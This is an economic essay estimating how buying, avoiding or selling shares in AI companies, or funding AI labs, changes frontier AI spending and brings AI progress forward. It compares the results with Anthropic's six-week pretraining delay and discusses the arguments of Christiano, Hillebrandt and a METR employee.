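Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers' labour doesn't limit progress, which is contestable. Suppose that 1% more computing power would improve algorithms by 1% and allow training runs 1% larger, a gain of about 2%. If labour makes up half of what goes into better algorithms, the extra computing power improves them by only 0.5%. The total gain is then 1.5%, so the time gained falls by a quarter.

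AI now does some of this labour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A lab can therefore turn some of its extra computing power into extra research labour, which makes the 1% more valuable. But if AI speeds up research as a whole, the same lead is worth less time. If capabilities advanced three times as fast for reasons other than computing power, a 1% lead would be worth about 21 hours instead of 63.

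### Why an extra dollar may buy less than it seems to

Computing power is scarce in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May, so a dollar rents 23% less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, which estimated that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) the world's chips can produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year and still not meet demand.

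Suppose supply is fixed, every customer has a fixed budget in dollars, and frontier labs use 40% of all AI computing power. If one lab spends an extra $1 million, the price rises slightly and all customers get a little less for their money. The other labs bear about 40% of that loss, so frontier labs as a group gain about $600,000 worth of computing, and k is 0.6.

Sometimes a rival bears the whole loss. This year Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI would have used those computers for its own research, most of that money moved research from one lab to another, and k was close to zero at first. But xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to more than twice the computing power that both sites had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's rent helps pay for the expansion, k rises later.

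The scarcest input limits how much extra spending can speed up AI development. A data centre needs processors, memory, electricity and people who can build and run it. If memory makers can't increase production this year, a lab with more money can get more memory only by outbidding other buyers, and extra processors would sit idle without that memory. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and training new ones takes years.

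Labs also pay more for computing capacity at short notice. Such capacity made up about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. The central value of k, 0.5, allows for this premium.

Over several years, supply responds. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the labs' growing share of computing power tends to lower k. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 80% within five years. They could then take little from other customers, so k would fall to 0.2 or less if supply and budgets were fixed. For k to be near 1, suppliers would have to build enough extra capacity that no other customer loses any.

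### A six-week delay for comparison

Anthropic recently postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

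The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Its model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and train existing models further during the delay. If final training runs use about a tenth of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, delaying them by 42 days would lose the equivalent of about four days of research. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic used the idle computers for something else.

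A 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new model for its own research would matter more. Lifland expects such a rule, if it lasted, to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A wait slows the research itself and applies to every new model, but its effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

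Two and a half days is 60 hours. At 63 hours per $1 billion, the pretraining delay has about the same effect as removing $950 million of frontier research.

### The four estimates

The first table gives the low, central and high value of each input. The low result combines all the low values and the high result combines all the high values, so the true value probably lies well inside each range. For d, "low" means the value that gives the smallest effect.

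| Input | $10,000 of a listed company | $1 billion moved into AI stocks | $1 billion in a public offering | $100 million in an early round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net purchase | $10,000 | $550 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| d | – | – | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.5 / −1 |
| s | – | – | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| m | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.06 / 0.4 / 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.5 | – |
| b, cents a year | 0 / 0.3 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2 | 0 / 0.3 / 1 | – |
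| f | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.8 |
| k | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 |

The second table gives the extra company spending and the time by which it brings AI progress forward.

| Investment | Low | Central | High | What drives the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of a listed company | $0 | $15 a year; 0.0004 seconds | $250 a year; 0.03 seconds | b |
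| $1 billion moved into AI stocks | $33,000 a year; 0.15 seconds | $1.1 million a year; 31 seconds | $16.5 million a year; 37 minutes | m and b |
| $1 billion in a public offering | $1 million by 2030; 9 seconds | $31 million by 2030; 18 minutes | $400 million by 2030; 10 hours | d |
| $100 million in an early round | $10 million; 23 seconds | $50 million; 19 minutes | $200 million; 10 hours | d and f |

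In this estimate, a buyer purchases and keeps **$10,000 of shares in a listed company** that is cash-rich, like Microsoft. The purchase adds $5,000 to the company's market value and $15 to its yearly spending. A quarter of that $15 goes to frontier research, and half of that quarter adds to the industry's total, which is a little under $2. It would take about 500 million such purchases, worth $5 trillion, to match the six-week delay. The effect is zero if managers ignore the share price, so b matters most. The estimated effect may be slightly too high because it treats a dollar of equipment like a dollar of rent, although the company will use the equipment for several years.

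**An investor moves $1 billion from a broad index into AI stocks.** AI companies already make up about 45% of the S&P 500, so the investor already held $450 million of their shares and adds only $550 million. With an m of 0.4, the companies' combined value rises by $220 million. With a b of 0.5 cents per dollar, they spend $1.1 million more a year. This b is higher than Microsoft's because the group includes companies that depend on outside money. The low and high values of m differ by a factor of 25 and those of b by a factor of 20, so better evidence on either would narrow the range by about the same amount.

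**$1 billion bought from the company in a large public offering.** The company resembles Anthropic in November 2026. It receives nearly all of the $1 billion, but others would have supplied $950 million of it. The company spends half of the remaining $50 million, or $25 million, by the end of 2030. The effect through the later share price adds about $1.5 million a year, or $6 million over four years. Since most of the spending comes late, the estimate uses the lower rate of 32 hours per $1 billion to convert it into time. The central result is about a two-hundredth of the six-week delay. The result depends most on displacement, because the share of the money that others would not have supplied ranges from 1% to 30%.

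**$100 million in an early round that few others would fund.** The central case uses the same d as FTX's investment in Anthropic and assumes the lab spends all the money within a few years. In the high case, the investor's example attracts another $100 million. A young lab may spend 80% of its money on research, but most young labs never reach the frontier. The central f of 0.2 therefore assumes that a dollar of their research contributes a quarter as much to frontier progress as a dollar of a leading lab's. That fraction is a guess, and it affects the result about as much as displacement does. The result is about the same as for the public offering, which involves ten times as much money.

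The last estimate leaves out the chance that the lab becomes another Anthropic. Suppose this chance is 1 in 100, and that such a lab would add $1 billion a year to frontier research, beyond what its staff, customers and investors would have contributed elsewhere. At today's rate, $1 billion a year corresponds to 63 hours, so a 1 in 100 chance of it adds about 38 minutes, which is twice the central estimate. An unlikely success may therefore account for most of the expected effect of an early investment.

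### Mistakes that change the answer most

Counting the whole purchase as money the company receives causes the largest errors. If all of a $1 billion purchase went to additional frontier research, it would bring AI forward by 63 hours. That is about 200 times the central estimate for the public offering and 7,000 times the estimate for the switch into AI stocks.

The opposite mistake is to treat a tiny percentage as zero. The $1.1 million in the second estimate is about a millionth of the $1 trillion a year that the world will soon spend on AI infrastructure. A millionth of a year is still 32 seconds, and the effect applies to everyone AI affects.

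Another easy mistake is to divide extra research money by all AI infrastructure spending instead of by R, which gives an answer ten times too low. It is also easy to confuse yearly amounts with one-off amounts. The $15 in the first estimate recurs every year the buyer holds the shares, while a lab can spend the cash from a funding round only once.

Multiplying one buyer's result doesn't give the combined effect of all buyers, either. If every investor in Anthropic's offering had refused to buy, nobody would have been left to replace them, and the company would have gone without most of the $91.6 billion.

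## Comparing the effect of avoiding AI shares with its cost

Avoiding AI shares reduces AI spending only slightly, but it may also cost the investor very little. Both amounts depend on how many shares the investor gives up. How much any lost profit matters also depends on what the investor would have done with it.

### Why the first dollar costs so little

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in an interview that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective for its cost (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). He reasoned that an investor who already holds the best mix of shares loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, just as someone at the top of a smooth hill loses almost no height by taking one step. The effect on the company, however, is proportional to the amount sold.

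A standard model, in which investors like high average returns and dislike variance, can put numbers on this. Suppose an investor has $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund, including $45,000 in AI companies, and considers this the best portfolio. The investor then sells some AI shares and buys other investments that replace them as closely as possible. If AI shares are as volatile as the market:

Yearly cost ≈ ½ × wealth × market risk premium × (1 − ρ²) × x²

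Here x is the fraction of wealth the investor moves out of AI shares, and ρ is the correlation between AI shares and the rest. The cost is the guaranteed payment that would make up for the worse portfolio. The table uses the earlier middle values: a risk premium of 6%, a correlation of 0.8, m = 0.4 and b = 0.5 cents.

| AI shares sold | Yearly cost to the investor | Yearly fall in company spending | Fall per dollar of cost |
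|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.11 | $2 | $18.50 |
| $10,000 | $10.80 | $20 | $1.85 |
| $45,000 (all) | $219 | $90 | $0.41 |

Selling ten times as many shares has ten times the effect but costs a hundred times as much.

Christiano also noticed that the ratio of benefit to cost doesn't depend on how far other investors offset the sale. If the correlation were 0.93, other shares would be better substitutes for AI shares. Other investors would need a smaller discount to buy the seller's shares, and m would fall from 0.39 to 0.15. But the seller could also replace the AI shares more easily, so the cost would fall by the same proportion.

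Small practical costs can easily exceed the benefit in the first row of the table. Christiano wouldn't want to pay a fund fee of 0.1% a year instead of 0.074% just to avoid some companies. On $100,000, that difference is $26 a year, which is more than the total benefit of selling $10,000 of shares if the investor values a one-dollar cut in AI spending at one dollar. Selling can also bring forward a tax bill.

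Christiano's solution is a separate fund that sells short the companies its investors dislike, which means borrowing their shares, selling them and buying them back later. The fund would also buy shares in similar companies to cancel most of the risk. Investors could put perhaps 0.1% or 1% of their money into it and leave their other investments unchanged. Christiano gives the example of two poultry producers, one of which treats its animals much worse. A fund that shorted that producer and bought the other would gain or lose little from changes that affected the whole poultry industry.

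The case for avoiding AI shares is weaker for someone who owns none and expects them to do very well. *Investing in light of AI risk* gives a first-person account of staying out of Nvidia despite being convinced that its share price would soar. Suppose such an investor expects Nvidia to beat the market by 10 percentage points a year and would otherwise hold $20,000 of its shares. In the same model, holding none costs about $1,000 a year, after allowing for risk, and reduces Nvidia's spending by about $30. Holding $19,000 instead of the full $20,000 would cost only $2.50 a year.

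### Hillebrandt's replies

Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote a report on impact investing with John Halstead, was not persuaded by Christiano. He first replied that selling doesn't move share prices much, because they return to the value of the company's future profits. In *Is impact investing impactful?*, Halstead estimates that prices probably recover fully within about six months. If m started at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero over six months, it would average 0.025 over five years, a twentieth of the middle estimate.

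The evidence on prices only partly supports this reply. Studies of past divestment campaigns found little sign of lasting price falls, but they could easily have missed them. If some investors permanently refuse to hold a share, its price can also settle below its old level without the share being underpriced, because the remaining holders require a higher return.

Halstead accepts that an industry couldn't exist if nobody invested in it, and concludes that divestment must have a lasting effect beyond some tipping point. Models of the cost of capital don't require a tipping point, because in them even one person's sale has an effect.

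The second reply, which has much better support, is that a lower share price hardly changes what a company produces, especially if it has plenty of cash. For AI companies, the middle estimates of b are between 0.3 and 2 cents a year, which is why selling $10,000 of shares reduces spending by only $20 in the table. But the table already includes this weak effect, so it isn't a reason to reduce the estimate again.

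Hillebrandt agrees that the first unit of divestment is free but says divestment doesn't scale, because the cost rises with each further sale and someone has to set up the funds and choose the companies. Christiano also expects the total effect to be small, but thinks it may still justify organising a fund. They disagree mainly about whether a very good ratio of effect to cost matters when the amounts are tiny.

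Finally, Hillebrandt replies that the same money could do more good elsewhere. The fossil fuel industry earns about $10 trillion a year and emits about 35 billion tons of carbon dioxide, or one ton for every $285 of revenue. If each dollar that investors give up reduces the industry's revenue by $10, avoiding a ton would cost them about $29. He thinks research on clean energy could achieve more for the money, though he wasn't fully confident in the calculation.

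This reply matters most when avoiding the shares means giving up a lot of profit. It barely applies to the first row of the table, where the investor gives up 11 cents a year, which is too little to do much with.

### Investing in Nvidia and donating the gains

In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong, ashl, in *ashl's Shortform*, argued that Big Tech's borrowing had made share purchases more likely to increase AI spending. An employee of METR replied that this effect is tiny compared with what an investor could achieve by donating the profits. The employee's calculation has five steps:

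1. Nvidia will probably spend $2 trillion on building AI infrastructure over the next couple of years, or perhaps $1 trillion if governments or companies pause AI development. A pause would therefore prevent $1 trillion of spending.
2. If AI looks unacceptably dangerous, there is at least a 2.5% chance that METR contributes substantially to a pause. Suppose its contribution is then 10%. METR's expected effect is $1 trillion × 2.5% × 10%, or $2.5 billion less spending.
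3. If another $50 million doubled this effect, each dollar donated would prevent $50 of spending.
4. Now suppose someone invests $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it goes to the build-out, adding $2.5 billion. A $50 million donation would cancel this, and $50 million is 1% of the investment.
5. Nvidia's shares have beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over five years. This is 500 times the 1% needed, so investing and donating wins by a factor of more than a hundred.

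The calculation assumes that half the money reaches the build-out, which is far too much for shares bought on an exchange. Correcting this strengthens the employee's case. With an m of 0.5 and a b of 0.3 cents, a $5 billion purchase adds $7.5 million a year to Nvidia's spending, or $37.5 million over five years, about a seventieth of the $2.5 billion in the calculation. Some of the extra money may reach frontier labs through Nvidia's own investments. The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares* reports that Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into these labs.

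The assumption that Nvidia will keep outperforming is much harder to defend. Its price already reflects what investors expect of it, so its past gains are a poor forecast. METR also couldn't use the $25 billion from a 500% gain on $5 billion as effectively as its next $50 million. The employee suggests giving to a dozen other AI safety charities or making political donations instead, but these alternatives would help a small donor more than a very large one.

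The estimate of the donation's influence on a pause is mostly guesswork. The 2.5% applies only if AI looks unacceptably dangerous. If there is a 20% chance of that, each donated dollar prevents $10 of spending instead of $50. More money also may not double METR's influence, since it may be short of skilled staff rather than cash.

In reply, ashl pointed out that the result depends mostly on the assumptions about METR, and that companies may also have powerful ways to use money. If a dollar of lobbying against a pause protected $20 of AI spending, a company could undo much of what the donors achieved. The METR employee answered that companies use their best lobbying opportunities first, so a slightly richer Nvidia would gain far less than $20 per extra dollar. METR's work is also mostly science, and companies would find it hard to argue against large, clear results.

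Lobbying changes the comparison less than ashl suggests, because buying shares on an exchange gives the company no cash. If Nvidia put 1% of its extra spending into lobbying, and each lobbying dollar protected $20 of AI spending, the purchase's total effect would rise by about a fifth.

### If AI shares do no better than the market

An investor who expects AI shares to earn the same as other shares could hold other shares, give the same amount to charity and avoid the small increase in AI spending. Avoiding AI shares is then slightly better. Avoiding $10,000 of Nvidia shares would reduce the company's spending by about $75 over five years. If a donated dollar prevents $50 of spending, a donation of $1.50 would have the same effect.

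The table shows the total extra return an investor would have to earn over five years, and donate, to cancel the effect of buying the shares.

| Extra company spending per dollar invested, over five years | If a donated dollar prevents $50 | If a donated dollar prevents $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents (the METR employee's assumption) | 1% | 50% |
| 5 cents (a listed company that depends on outside money) | 0.1% | 5% |
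| 0.75 cents (a cash-rich listed company) | 0.015% | 0.75% |

Even a modest expected advantage in returns is enough to justify buying shares in a cash-rich company, as long as the investor actually donates the gains. If each donated dollar prevents only $1 of spending, an advantage of 15 basis points a year would be enough.

The cost of avoiding AI shares depends on their risk as well as their average return. Suppose AI shares have the same average yearly return as the market but are twice as volatile, with a standard deviation of 30% instead of 15%. If money in the market typically grows by 5% a year, money held only in AI shares typically grows by about 1.6%, because large losses are hard to recover from. Moving everything into AI shares could therefore leave a donor with less to give.

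If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably do well just when safety work is most urgent, which makes them a useful hedge. But many donors to safety work own Anthropic shares, so charities may already have plenty of money if AI shares rise.

People who own AI shares may also start to hope for an AI boom and play down the risks. If the investor works on AI policy, this bias could do far more than $75 worth of harm, so a small holding may not be worth it.

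One participant in a discussion in *Caruso's Quick takes* finds it understandable that people who work on AI safety invest their savings in Nvidia, but takes a different view of an investment firm that invests its clients' money in AI companies. The firm's purchases can be much larger than its founder's savings, and most of the profit goes to clients who may not donate any of it.

### Selling a large stake

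Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors own far more shares than an ordinary investor. According to one rough estimate, selling 10% of the company's shares evenly over the six months after its public offering would lower the price by about 8%, which implies an m of 0.8. The estimate came from a quick question to Claude, and the person who asked considered it unstable, but it is within the range that economists' studies support.

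At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so these sales would total $150 billion and lower its market value by $120 billion. If b is 0.3 cents, Anthropic would then spend $360 million less a year. With the central values for the public offering, that would delay AI progress by about seven hours for each year at today's level of spending. A founder who sold 1% of the company would cause a tenth of this delay, or about 40 minutes.

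Much of the fall in the share price may happen whatever one founder decides. Investors expect insiders to sell eventually, so the price probably already reflects some of these sales, and waiting a year mostly changes when the rest of the fall comes. But investors may take a founder's sale as a sign that the company is in trouble, and the price could then fall by more than selling that many shares would otherwise cause.

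Selling can reduce a large holder's risk. Someone with 90% of their wealth in Anthropic holds too much of it unless they expect exceptional returns, so their first sales make them better off and also slightly reduce AI spending. But they give up votes, which could matter if they want to influence how carefully the company develops AI. The price also falls as they sell. If it falls steadily by 8% over $150 billion of sales, they receive 4% less on average, a loss of $6 billion.

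How the seller uses the money matters more than the sale itself. A founder who sold a 1% stake in the company would receive about $15 billion. Even if charities could prevent only 10 cents of AI spending per dollar donated, giving them the full amount would prevent $1.5 billion of spending, about 40 times what the sale prevents in a year.

### If faster AI is good

An investor who thinks faster AI is good can use the same calculations with the sign reversed. Holding $1,000 more of AI shares than the best portfolio contains costs about 11 cents a year and adds about $2 to company spending. The cost rises faster than the effect, so the investor should still keep the extra holding small. Someone who mainly wants to speed AI up would do better to fund a promising young lab that other investors have overlooked, where each dollar might add 50 cents of spending.

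In the 2019 interview, Christiano considered faster AI progress roughly neutral for the long-term future but reasonably good for people and animals over the next hundred years. On that view, investors have little reason to avoid AI shares merely because buying them speeds up AI, though they might still prefer companies that take more care.

Uncertainty about whether faster AI is harmful or beneficial shrinks the expected harm or benefit of buying shares. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that faster AI is harmful and a 40% chance that it is equally beneficial. The expected harm from a purchase is then a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of what it would be if they were sure faster AI was harmful. Buying $10,000 of Nvidia shares would be like adding $3 a year to harmful spending instead of $15.
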